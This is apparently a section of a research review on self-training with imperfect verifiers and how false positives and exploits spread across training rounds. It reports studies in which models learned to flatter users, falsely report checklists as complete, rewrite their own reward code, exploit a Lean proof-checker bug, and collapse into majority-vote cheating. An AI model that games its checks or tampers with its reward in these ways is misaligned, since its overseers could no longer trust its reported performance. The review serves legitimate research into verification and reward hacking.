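None of the experiments in this section tests the growth formula directly. To do that, researchers would have to let a model choose between honest work and an exploit, filter its attempts with a flawed verifier, retrain it, and count the exploits after every round. Some of the experiments report mainly accuracy, which can show that training has stalled but not how many false positives caused it. Others count exploits, but on tasks where cheating was the only way to pass.

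### Checking answers compared with checking reasoning

In a separate study from the one on MBPP, *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on its own solutions for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a filter selected some of them, and Zhang fine-tuned the latest model on the selected solutions. False positives in this study are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty working, such as one that contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45.

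Zhang compared several filters. With no filter, one random solution per problem went into the training data. The answer-only filter kept every solution with the right final answer. The step-checking filter also recomputed the equations it could find and required at least 80% of them to be correct. It also rejected solutions in which a quantity changed sharply without explanation or took an impossible value, such as a negative number of people. The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

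| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

With answer-only filtering, scores stopped improving but did not collapse. They fell from 86.6% to 85.8%, a drop of less than a point, and Zhang says scores can vary by one to two points between evaluations of the same model. Keeping the solutions that agreed with a majority vote gave almost the same curve.

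The benefit of checking the steps took time to appear. After one round, the step-checked model was 0.6 points behind the answer-only model, and after five rounds it was 5.2 points ahead. Comparing the two filters for only one round would have made the extra checks look useless. The step-checked model also did better on MATH-500, a set of harder problems that Zhang did not use for training. The starting model solved 45.5% of them, the final answer-only model 46.2%, and the final step-checked model 51.2%.

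Zhang's explanation for the stall is that the model learns faulty reasoning from lucky solutions and that the errors compound from round to round. The counts in the paper suggest something milder. They give the share of right-answer solutions that failed the arithmetic check:

| Filter | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Right answer | 15.9% | 15.3% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 15.9% | 9.1% |

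Under answer-only filtering, the rate of faulty arithmetic stayed level. The selection rule predicts this for a tie, because the answer matcher accepts solutions with and without faulty arithmetic equally often. Zhang also reports that the share of right-answer solutions passing all the checks stayed flat or drifted down, so the stall may come from a constant level of bad examples rather than a growing one. A loss of variety may also have contributed, since the answer-only model's solutions to the same problem became more alike than those of the step-checked model.

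In the last row, the step-checking filter removed every solution that failed the arithmetic check, so a model that matched its training data exactly would have stopped writing them after one round. After four rounds, solutions that failed the check still made up 9.1% of the trained model's right-answer solutions, which corresponds to a fall of about 13% per round.

In the row without a filter, however, there was nothing to select for, so an ideal model would have stayed the same. The decline in that row must therefore come from imperfect learning.

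In the first round, the answer-only filter kept 46,836 solutions and the step-checking filter kept 30,983. The larger set gave the worse final result, so a shortage of data can't explain the stall. The step checks are crude, though, and let some faulty solutions through, because any solution without an equation the program can read passes the arithmetic check automatically.

### Gains also shrink under an exact verifier

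Slowing gains are weak evidence of false positives, because gains can shrink without them. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on small text-editing puzzles. The model sees two examples of an input and its output, such as a date in two formats, and writes a short program that makes the same change. An interpreter then runs the program on examples the model has not seen. Strozzi kept only the programs that worked on all of these unseen examples, so the training data contained practically no false positives.

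Strozzi repeated the process four times with different random seeds, for two rounds each, and measured the share of 200 test tasks for which at least one of eight programs was right. That share rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second on easy tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on hard tasks.

This probably happened because the model was running out of tasks it could already solve occasionally. In one run, training raised the share of easy tasks solved within eight attempts from 46.0% to 53.0%, but with 64 attempts the starting model solved 68.0% and the trained model 61.5%. The trained model produced familiar solutions more often but had not learned new ones. In all four runs, the starting model solved more tasks than the trained one at 64 attempts, on both easy and hard tasks.

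Zhang's result is stronger evidence than a slowing curve alone because both training runs started from the same model and the same problems, and only the run with the weaker filter stalled. But Strozzi's two rounds are too few to show what would happen by round five with an exact verifier.

Strozzi's measurements also show how many errors a weaker verifier would have accepted if it had checked only the two examples the model could see. Before self-training, the model wrote at least one program that fitted both examples for 59.4% of the easy tasks, but a fully correct one for only 46.7%. So for about one in five of the tasks with an accepted program, the weaker verifier would have accepted only false positives.

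### Three rounds with a strict launch test

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of filtering on the Godot game projects described earlier. They first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 example projects. In each round, the latest model wrote eight projects for each of the 111 training briefs, and the researchers kept up to two per brief that launched without errors. They then trained the base model again on the 111 examples plus the projects they had kept. They tested on 25 briefs from four game genres that were not in the training data.

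The share of test projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave averages of 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved more slowly, from 3.5% to 17.0%.

Part of this growth could have come from having more data, since the rounds supplied 67, 123 and 186 accepted projects. To test the effect of quality separately, Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with 67 projects from a later model. The clean-launch rate reached 22.4%, compared with 13.6% for the first model's projects. Better models therefore produced better training data. Adding 67 exact copies of the original examples lowered the rate to 5.6%.

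The researchers then repeated the first round with the lenient check. Of the 67 projects they kept, 54 failed the strict test. After training on them, the model's projects launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, so the lenient check had erased the first-round gain. The selection rule also implies no gain, since the lenient check accepts working and broken projects at almost the same rate.

Zhou and colleagues ran the lenient check for only one round, so they did not measure whether its errors compound. Their result may be a poor basis for guessing whether they do, because the first-round results in Zhang's experiment put the two filters in the wrong order.

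The strict test also has false positives if the goal is a game that matches the brief. Zhou and colleagues used a separate judging model, which they kept out of training, to count the projects that both launched and implemented the brief. The first two rows of the table give their figures, and the other two are calculated from those by subtraction and division.

| Per 100 test projects | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
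|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch cleanly | 8.8 | 13.6 | 30.9 | 42.2 |
| Launch and implement the brief | 5.0 | 7.4 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| Launch but do not implement it | 3.8 | 6.2 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| Precision of the launch test | 57% | 54% | 40% | 34% |

The number of projects that did what the brief asked nearly tripled, while the number that launched without doing so grew about sevenfold. The second number is the closest these studies come to a round-by-round count of false positives under repeated filtering, and it rose in every round.

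The rise could have happened without an exploit. The launch test accepts both kinds of project, so it favors neither. More likely, the model learned to write code without syntax errors faster than it learned to design games. All 815 of the first model's failures on the training briefs contained a syntax error. As these errors disappeared, projects that ignored the brief began to pass. False positives can therefore grow by replacing rejected attempts, without displacing good ones.

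The exact percentages depend on the judge, which reads the code without playing the game. It approved only 19 of 25 reference projects, so the true precision is probably higher than the table shows. But it rejected all 25 copies of a generic project that launched cleanly but contained no real game. In a separate automatic test, which ran the projects and looked for responses to player input, the number of test briefs with at least one working, responsive project also rose, from 10 to 15 of 25.

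These results also give a rough idea of how fast real training moves. Although every project that Zhou and colleagues added had launched cleanly, the first round closed only about 5% of the gap between the starting clean-launch rate and 100%. The second and third rounds closed 20% and 16% of the gap that remained each time. At a similar pace, with the model moving 15% of the way towards the accepted data in each round, an exploit with a growth factor of 2 would double its share about every five rounds while it was rare, instead of nearly every round.

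### What does a false positive cost?

Zhou and colleagues also tested intermediate levels of precision in the APPS experiment described earlier, keeping the problems and original examples the same. The table shows the average gain on 470 held-out problems across 23 training runs with different random seeds.

| Share of programs that were correct | Measured gain (points) | Gain if proportional |
|---|---|---|
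| 100% | 7.39 | – |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

With π for the precision of the training data, the results fit a simple rule:

gain at precision π ≈ π × gain at full precision

By this rule, a round that used the example verifier (TPR of 1, FPR of 5%, 83% of accepted data correct) would lose about a sixth of its possible gain.

A further experiment shows that wrong programs do harm beyond taking the place of correct ones, though the rule might suggest otherwise. In a set of 944 programs, replacing a quarter of the correct ones with wrong ones lowered the held-out score by 2.17 points. Deleting the 236 wrong programs and training on the remaining 708 reduced the drop to 0.91 points, and filling the gaps with copies of correct programs eliminated it.

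The effect of a false positive also depends on how wrong the program is. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on incorrect programs that passed at least half of their tests. The model still gained 2.11 points, about 40% of the 5.15-point gain from training on fully correct programs. Training on programs that were merely valid Python left the score unchanged and reduced the number of problems the model could solve within eight attempts. A verifier whose false positives are near misses is therefore much less harmful than one that accepts anything.

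False negatives did almost no harm compared with false positives, as the earlier figures showed. When the researchers split a 25% error rate evenly between false positives and false negatives, the score dropped by 0.87 points. That is close to 0.79, half the drop when a quarter of the samples were wrong.

This holds only if enough correct programs remain. Zhou and colleagues drew 48 attempts per problem, so they could discard most of the correct ones and still fill the training set. With fewer attempts, some problems would drop out of the training set entirely.

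More sampling does not make up for a weak verifier. When the filter required programs to pass every test, raising attempts per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points. When it accepted programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all, the same increase added 0.31 points, which could be chance. The strict filter did better with 8 attempts than the weaker filter did with 32.

Under GRPO, false negatives were at least as harmful as false positives. With a clean verifier, 48.8% of groups had no effect on training because all their attempts got the same verdict. When the verifier wrongly rejected a quarter of correct attempts, that share fell to 14.1%, since a group of eight correct attempts has only a 10% chance (0.75^8) of having none rejected. Most of the groups that should have had no effect instead trained the model away from correct programs. When the verifier wrongly accepted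 a quarter of incorrect attempts, the share of groups with no effect fell only to 36.7%, because false positives can't change the verdicts in a group where every attempt is correct.

On held-out problems, the model with false negatives scored 1.90 points below the one with false positives. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.08 points to a gain of 0.96, so it is unclear from this experiment which error is worse for final performance under GRPO. The experiment does show that false negatives do little harm only with filtering.

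All of these losses are for one round. The wrong programs that the researchers deliberately inserted were also ordinary failures, with no shared trick that would get the next round's programs accepted. The linear rule therefore describes the immediate loss and can't predict whether an exploit would spread. With the strict filter, a second round on APPS added another 2.6 points on a smaller set of 150 problems.

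### Experiments in which only cheating could pass

Several older experiments counted exploits as training went on. In one, researchers put GPT-3.5 Turbo through 15 rounds of expert iteration on four kinds of task with flawed scoring. For one kind, the scoring rewarded the model for telling users what they already believed. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each of 400 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each.

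The researchers then tested the model on four other kinds of task. In one, it had to choose between a correct program that failed a faulty test and a program that just listed the expected outputs. Across the four, cheating became 2.6 times as common on average, though the increase ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points depending on the task. The model also began to reason more often about how its answer would be evaluated. The researchers tested the model between rounds as well as at the end, so they measured directly how cheating spread to new tasks.

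Denison and colleagues (2024) arranged five such tasks in order of seriousness, from flattery to a chance to rewrite the code that calculates the model's reward. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) describe the earlier study's main result, that models trained on the milder tasks could go on to tamper with their reward. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, using one round of filtering and fine-tuning per task.

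The sample counts show how quickly a model can pick up an exploit. In the third task, the model could earn a high score by falsely reporting that a checklist was complete, although a note in the file warned that the user would check. The fourth task was the same without the note. Before training, GPT-4o mini never cheated on either task in 10,240 attempts.

With standard expert iteration, two of the three runs ended before the third task because the model no longer produced enough successful cheats to train on. In the remaining run, the researchers collected 19 cheats on the third task, with a limit of 1.5 million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes). After fine-tuning the model on those 19, they collected 342 on the fourth task, with a limit of 100,000 tokens. If both stages used their full limits, the rate of successful cheating per token rose about 270-fold in one round.

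That is far faster than models learned in the experiments by Zhang and by Zhou and colleagues. Misreporting a checklist is a simple behaviour, while sound arithmetic and working game code take many separate skills. The speed at which models learned those skills may therefore be a poor guide to how fast an exploit would spread.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also let the model see its score, reflect and try again, up to five times in one conversation. This made it easier for the model to find cheats. Without any training, GPT-4o mini cheated on the fourth task in about 2% of conversations. When the researchers used this method to collect training data, the model rewrote its own reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely within those runs. It never did so after standard expert iteration.

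These experiments don't show whether a small share of exploits grows. McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that every sample they kept was a cheat, whereas in realistic training cheats would probably be a small fraction. Every kept sample was a cheat because the honest pass rate was zero, as on the impossible coding tasks. Countdown-Code started with a more realistic 1.2% share of cheats, but cheating grew during reinforcement learning, not through repeated filtering.

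### A proof checker with a bug

At least one published model trained with repeated filtering has produced false positives. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each proof. They used expert iteration on problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved, with Lean as the verifier. They then trained the main models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using Lean's verdict as the main reward.

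On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had not. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller model's proofs often used two Lean tools for cardinal numbers, which describe the sizes of sets, and that the larger model's proofs did not. They presented this as a new skill that the smaller model had gained through reinforcement learning.

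Some of those proofs were invalid. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, traced the problem to a bug in Lean 4.9.0, the version Ren and colleagues used for their evaluations. The bug involves `apply?`, a command that helps people who are still working on a proof by searching Lean's library for a useful theorem. If the command remains in a finished proof, it fills the gap with a placeholder, and Lean normally warns about that.

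The combination that looked like a new skill triggered the bug. In the invalid proofs, the cardinal-number tools led to a second error, which stopped Lean before it issued the warning and before its core checker had examined the theorem. Lean then reported no problem, and the proof counted as a success.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three such proofs among the published results, including two PutnamBench solutions from the 7-billion-parameter model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) adds another from the same model. That proof tries several ordinary methods before `apply?`, so it would use the exploit only on problems that those methods can't solve. Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug, and according to *Prover Agent* (2025), the second version of the DeepSeek paper reports corrected results.

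It is less certain whether the exploit grew during training. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model "might have learned" to use `apply?` this way while the larger one did not. The training history is consistent with that. Both models learned from proofs collected during expert iteration, but the smaller one also had its own stage of reinforcement learning, and only its proofs showed the cardinal-number pattern. Expert iteration also concentrated on unsolved problems, where an exploit helps most.

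Ren and colleagues don't report how many accepted proofs used `apply?` in each round, or how many of the 13 extra solutions depended on the bug. The exploit could have spread through filtering, reinforcement learning or both, or it could have stayed rare throughout. Researchers could find out which happened by counting the accepted proofs that contain `apply?` in each round's training data and rechecking them with a corrected version of Lean.

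## What if the verifier's error rate changes as the model changes?

A better model should produce cleaner training data. In the earlier example, precision was 83% when the model solved 20% of problems and 95% when it solved half, but the FPR stayed at 5%. If the FPR rose to 20% as the model improved, 100 attempts would supply 50 correct samples and 10 wrong ones, and the precision would still be 83%. Writing the precision formula in terms of odds shows why:

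odds that an accepted sample is correct = odds that an attempt is correct × TPR / FPR

In this example the model's odds of being right quadruple, from 1:4 to 1:1, and the FPR quadruples too, so the two changes cancel. If the FPR grew any faster, the training data would get worse as the model got better.

The FPR can rise because exploits make up a growing fraction of the wrong attempts, as in the earlier example where J fell below zero. It rose close to 1 with both near-miss verifiers that Egashira and colleagues tested. The FPR can also rise because a stronger model makes mistakes that are harder to spot, or because the developer uses the model itself as the verifier.

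### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the models it checked got stronger. The result comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where 15 language models checked one another's solutions without an answer key. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. These shares are its true negative rates, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. Since a TPR can't exceed 1, J was at most 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's solutions.

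The researchers compared the generators only on problems that they all sometimes got wrong, so the stronger models' errors were not just errors on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which the verifier could detect. When a strong model missed a case early on, the rest of its solution followed consistently from the mistake and looked sound. As the generators got stronger, the gap between GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers shrank, and filtering a strong generator's solutions with either one raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points.

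Harder problems lowered the TPR but did not consistently change the FPR. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct work when their own solution was wrong. If a developer adds harder problems each round, the honest pass rate s may therefore fall because the model solves fewer of them and because the verifier rejects more of its correct answers, and both effects increase an exploit's growth factor.

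Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found a similar pattern within one family of models. They had gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, judge solutions to GSM8K problems by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The fraction of wrong answers it accepted (β) rose from 0.12 (95% CI 0.08–0.17) for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 (95% CI 0.44–0.66) for the one with 14 billion. Between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the differences were within the noise.

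Larger models also make fewer mistakes, so a higher β does not necessarily mean worse data. The estimates are based on roughly 70 to 170 wrong answers per model, out of 300 problems. If the smallest model made about 170 errors and the 14-billion-parameter model about 70, the odds of a correct answer rose about 4.3-fold while β rose about 4.6-fold. If the TPR stayed the same, the share of wrong answers among those accepted would not have fallen, even though the larger model made less than half as many errors.

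In this study, replacing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-4.1, a stronger verifier, lowered β from 0.42 to about 0.05 on hard mathematics problems. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. That trade-off would be worthwhile for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where false negatives do little harm as long as enough correct samples remain, but it worked against Rajput and colleagues' aim of saving money by sending only rejected questions to an expensive model.

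All of these comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show how β changes while one model trains. Gupta and Joshi describe such a shift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key. They cite one measurement made during training, in which language models scored medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend. Unit tests may be more stable, because a program's plausibility doesn't affect whether it passes. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's runs with the leaky MBPP tests, the amount of wrong code that earned a reward did not grow over 800 steps.

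### A 3% error rate that was really 14–32%

Rajput and colleagues also tried to improve a small model, the student, through repeated training. The student answered each question and a verifier checked the answer. If the verifier rejected it, a stronger model, the teacher, supplied a replacement. In each round, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's replacements, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on the accepted answers.

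With a 7-billion-parameter student and gpt-4o-mini as verifier, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% in every round. The true error rate of the answers users would receive, measured with an answer key used only for that purpose, was between 14% and 32%. The same system with an untrained student had a true error rate of about 13%, so training had made the system much worse without changing the verifier's estimate.

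The error rate measured by the verifier could hardly have changed. Users receive either a student answer that the verifier has accepted or a replacement from the teacher. The researchers fixed the verifier's settings and stored its verdicts, so checking an accepted student answer again gives the same verdict. Only the teacher's answers can add to the measured error. The accepted student answers would all have counted as correct whether the verifier had missed 10% or 90% of the student's mistakes.

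The fine-tuning itself damaged the student, so these runs don't show false positives growing through selection. The runs used students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and teachers from two model families, and none improved the student. Some ended with an error rate near 100% after the student stopped writing answers in the expected format. Each run used a single random seed, so another run might follow a different path between 14% and 32%. The gap between the measured and true error rates is less likely to be due to chance, because it follows from how the system computes the measured rate.

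### Where would the error settle if training worked?

Rajput and colleagues also derive what should happen if the student did improve. Let q be the share of the student's answers that are wrong, and let β be the fraction of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Visible errors, which the verifier rejects, make up a share d = q(1 − β) of all answers, and hidden errors, which it accepts, make up a share b = qβ.

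Suppose each round of training removes a fraction c of the visible errors. General improvement may also remove some hidden errors, at a rate of γ for every visible error removed. Then:

next d = (1 − c) × d

next b = b − γ × c × d

Over many rounds, the visible errors shrink to zero. The total removed is the starting amount, q₀(1 − β₀), where the zeros mark values before training. The hidden errors therefore end at

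final b = q₀β₀ − γ × q₀(1 − β₀)

If γ is zero, nothing reduces the hidden errors, and the error rate settles at q₀β₀, the initial error rate times the fraction of errors the verifier initially accepts. The table shows a hypothetical student that starts with 40% of its answers wrong. The verifier accepts a quarter of those wrong answers, and training halves the visible errors each round.

| After round | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Total errors | β |
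|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 10% | 40.0% | 25% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 10% | 25.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 10% | 17.5% | 57% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 10% | 13.8% | 73% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 10% | 11.9% | 84% |

The verifier's false positive rate rises from 25% to 84%, even though its verdict on any particular answer never changes. The student does improve, but the verifier's rejection rate falls from 30% to about 2%, which makes the student look almost error-free.

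Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would leave more errors because it trains on the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the verifier also accepts all correct answers, the first round keeps 60 correct and 10 wrong answers out of every 100. A model that reproduces those data exactly is wrong 14.3% of the time on the same problems, and the verifier accepts every one of its errors. This is the earlier case in which each output is its own type, so the final error rate equals one minus the precision of the first round's data.

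The derivation assumes that the verifier always misses the same errors, that the questions come from an unchanging distribution, and that the teacher's errors on rejected questions fade away. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the researchers' measurements. If a stronger student makes more convincing mistakes, training may turn some errors the verifier catches into errors it misses, rather than into correct answers, and the error rate could then settle above q₀β₀.

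Because no real run improved the student, Rajput and colleagues tested the formula only in a synthetic model. The student was a simple ten-class classifier, and the verifier accepted every answer for inputs in one fixed region. The predicted floor, q₀β₀, was 33.4%. The table gives averages over 20 seeds after eight rounds.

| What the student trained on | True error | Error as judged by the verifier |
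|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.4% | 4.8% |
| Teacher's corrections | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Corrections and its own accepted answers | 29.6% | 4.5% |

Training on corrections brought the error below the predicted floor because the student's general improvement also fixed many hidden errors, with γ at about 0.83. Recycling accepted answers left more errors than corrections alone, as the theory predicts, but the error neither exceeded the floor nor rose over time. The researchers acknowledge that a lasting floor follows almost automatically from this setup, in which corrections never reach the region that the verifier can't check. The formula is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a language model, but nobody has measured such a floor in one.

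### When the majority vote is the answer key

A verifier built from the model being trained changes with every update. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the simplest version of such a verifier in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* For each mathematics problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, and the most common final answer served as the answer key. Solutions that matched it earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0.

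Rewarding attempts that match the majority answer works at first because the majority is right more often than a single attempt. The rewards can also be more accurate than the majority answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong attempts did not match the majority answer, even when that answer was also wrong, so they correctly received no reward.

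Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on several sets of problems. When it trained on 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as with a real answer key. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered problems with incoherent text followed by the number 1, and all its attempts passed because they agreed with each other.

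In the earlier formulas, an exploit's pass rate didn't depend on how common the exploit was. Under a majority vote it does, which may explain why the collapse was so sudden. Suppose the model answers "1" in a share x of its attempts at a problem, and a fraction m of the remaining attempts agree on their most common answer. With many attempts, "1" wins the vote if

x > m / (1 + m)

Below this threshold, "1" never passes and training makes it less common, while above it, "1" always passes and every other answer fails. The threshold is 44% on an easy problem where 80% of the honest attempts agree, and 9% on a hard problem where only 10% agree. The exploit can therefore start passing on hard problems first, and if the model then uses it more often everywhere, it can cross the threshold on easier ones.

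The experiments fit this account. When the researchers trained only on the easiest third of the problems, accuracy did not collapse within the same budget, whether they chose those problems using real answers or by how often the majority answer appeared. They suggest another reason: the reward quickly reached about 0.9 and left little to learn from. They also warn that longer training could still cause a collapse. On MATH, an easier set than the full competition set, the model did collapse after more than two passes through the data.

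Another run separated the effect of wrong answers from the effect of a verifier that changes with the model. The researchers collected majority answers from the original model once and used them as a fixed answer key. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the changing majority vote had at its best. The fixed key also contained wrong answers, but the model could not get "1" marked correct by writing it more often.

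In another majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the average reward kept rising while the share of accurate rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, so the reward did not reveal the collapse.

### When the model judges its own solutions

A developer can also prompt the model to judge its own solutions. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, did this with logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Gemma 3 4B wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer solutions it had judged correct over those it had judged incorrect.

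The untrained model judged solutions poorly, accepting 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones in a sample (J = 0.10). Its puzzle accuracy still rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% over three rounds. The third round may have added nothing, because 44.1% is the best result from four settings of how strongly the verdicts had to agree. The other three settings gave 40.4% to 42.6%, below the best result of round two.

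The gains shrank because the model was training on its own verdicts, not because it had nothing left to learn. When Qi and colleagues replaced those verdicts with real answers in the third round, accuracy reached 52.6%. Still, training on its own verdicts didn't cause a collapse. The model had also become a better judge after one round of training, so a verifier that changes with the model can improve as well as deteriorate.

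Larger models got more from their own feedback. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% after training on solutions it had criticised and revised, compared with 53.6% after training on its solutions labelled with real answers. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved under any self-judging method. These results come from a few rounds on fixed sets of puzzles, so they don't rule out the kind of collapse Shafayat and colleagues saw after hundreds of updates.

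### Can every update pass while the model gets worse?

Exact filtering never lowers the verifier's acceptance rate, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves the same for an idealised form of reinforcement learning with exact gradients. The share of exploits can still rise in both cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from automatic prompt rewriting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The rewriting program filled the explanations with vocabulary that the judge favoured. Their pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

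Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that the measured score and the true score can move in opposite directions at every step. In their model, an automatic check accepts an update only if the new program solves more tasks within a time limit. The true score also counts tasks that the program solves after the limit.

A program could solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update could then make it solve one more task quickly and stop attempting another.

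| Updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The check accepts all five updates because each one raises the number of tasks solved in time, but the true score falls from 10 to 5. In general, with 2k tasks, k accepted updates can raise the measured score from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

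The check never credits a wrong answer in this example, so its FPR on individual tasks is zero. The false positives are wrongly accepted updates. They result from false negatives on the tasks, because a slow correct answer scores zero and the program loses no credit by dropping it. A developer who keeps each round's model only if its benchmark score has risen could make the same mistake.

Moser and colleagues constructed these programs by hand, so the proof shows that such a decline is possible, not that training tends to produce one. The decline can happen without any deliberate attempt to fool the check. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, because the slow solutions that the updates removed would then count.

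## How does this relate to model collapse and earlier work on self-training?

Much of the theory about model collapse, the decline of models trained on their own output, leaves out the verifier. Rare kinds of output tend to disappear by chance when there is no verifier, but with one, a rare kind can come to make up most of the output if it passes more often than the rest. Variety can shrink in both cases, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not work for the other.

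### Collapse without a filter

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of model collapse, in which three kinds of error build up over the rounds. First, a finite sample can miss rare outputs. Second, the model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to two separate clusters. Third, the training procedure may settle on a poor fit even with unlimited data.

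Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, and each training set is a sample of M outputs from the previous model. An output with probability q is missing from the sample with probability

(1 − q)^M

Once an output disappears, it never comes back, so variety can only shrink, and eventually every output is the same. An output's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share, so an output that starts at 1% has a 99% chance of disappearing.

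That would usually take a long time. With 10,000 samples per round, a standard approximation from population genetics predicts that an output making up 1% of samples would take about 930 rounds on average to disappear. Over a handful of rounds, sampling error removes only outputs that appear a few times per round. Faster collapse must come from smaller samples or from the other two errors.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model predict the block that followed each one, and fine-tuned the next model on those predictions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, worsened from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text. When they mixed in a random 10% of it each time, performance fell only slightly.

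The generated text became more predictable over the generations, but it also included some that the first model would never have written. For example, the fifth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations, so part of the increase in predictability may come from that choice rather than from sampling error.

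### What keeping the old data changes

In that experiment, each round's generated data mostly replaced the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping all the earlier data. The researchers trained series of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Test error rose from model to model when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. The larger training set doesn't explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories but made the new set as large as the combined one.

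For linear regression they could calculate the error exactly. If E is the error of the first model, the error after n rounds is:

replacing: n × E

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacing the data gives an error of 10E, while accumulating it gives 1.55E. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the pool, so their noise moves the fitted line 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

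Accumulating data gave weaker protection to an image generator trained on faces. Its error still rose slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

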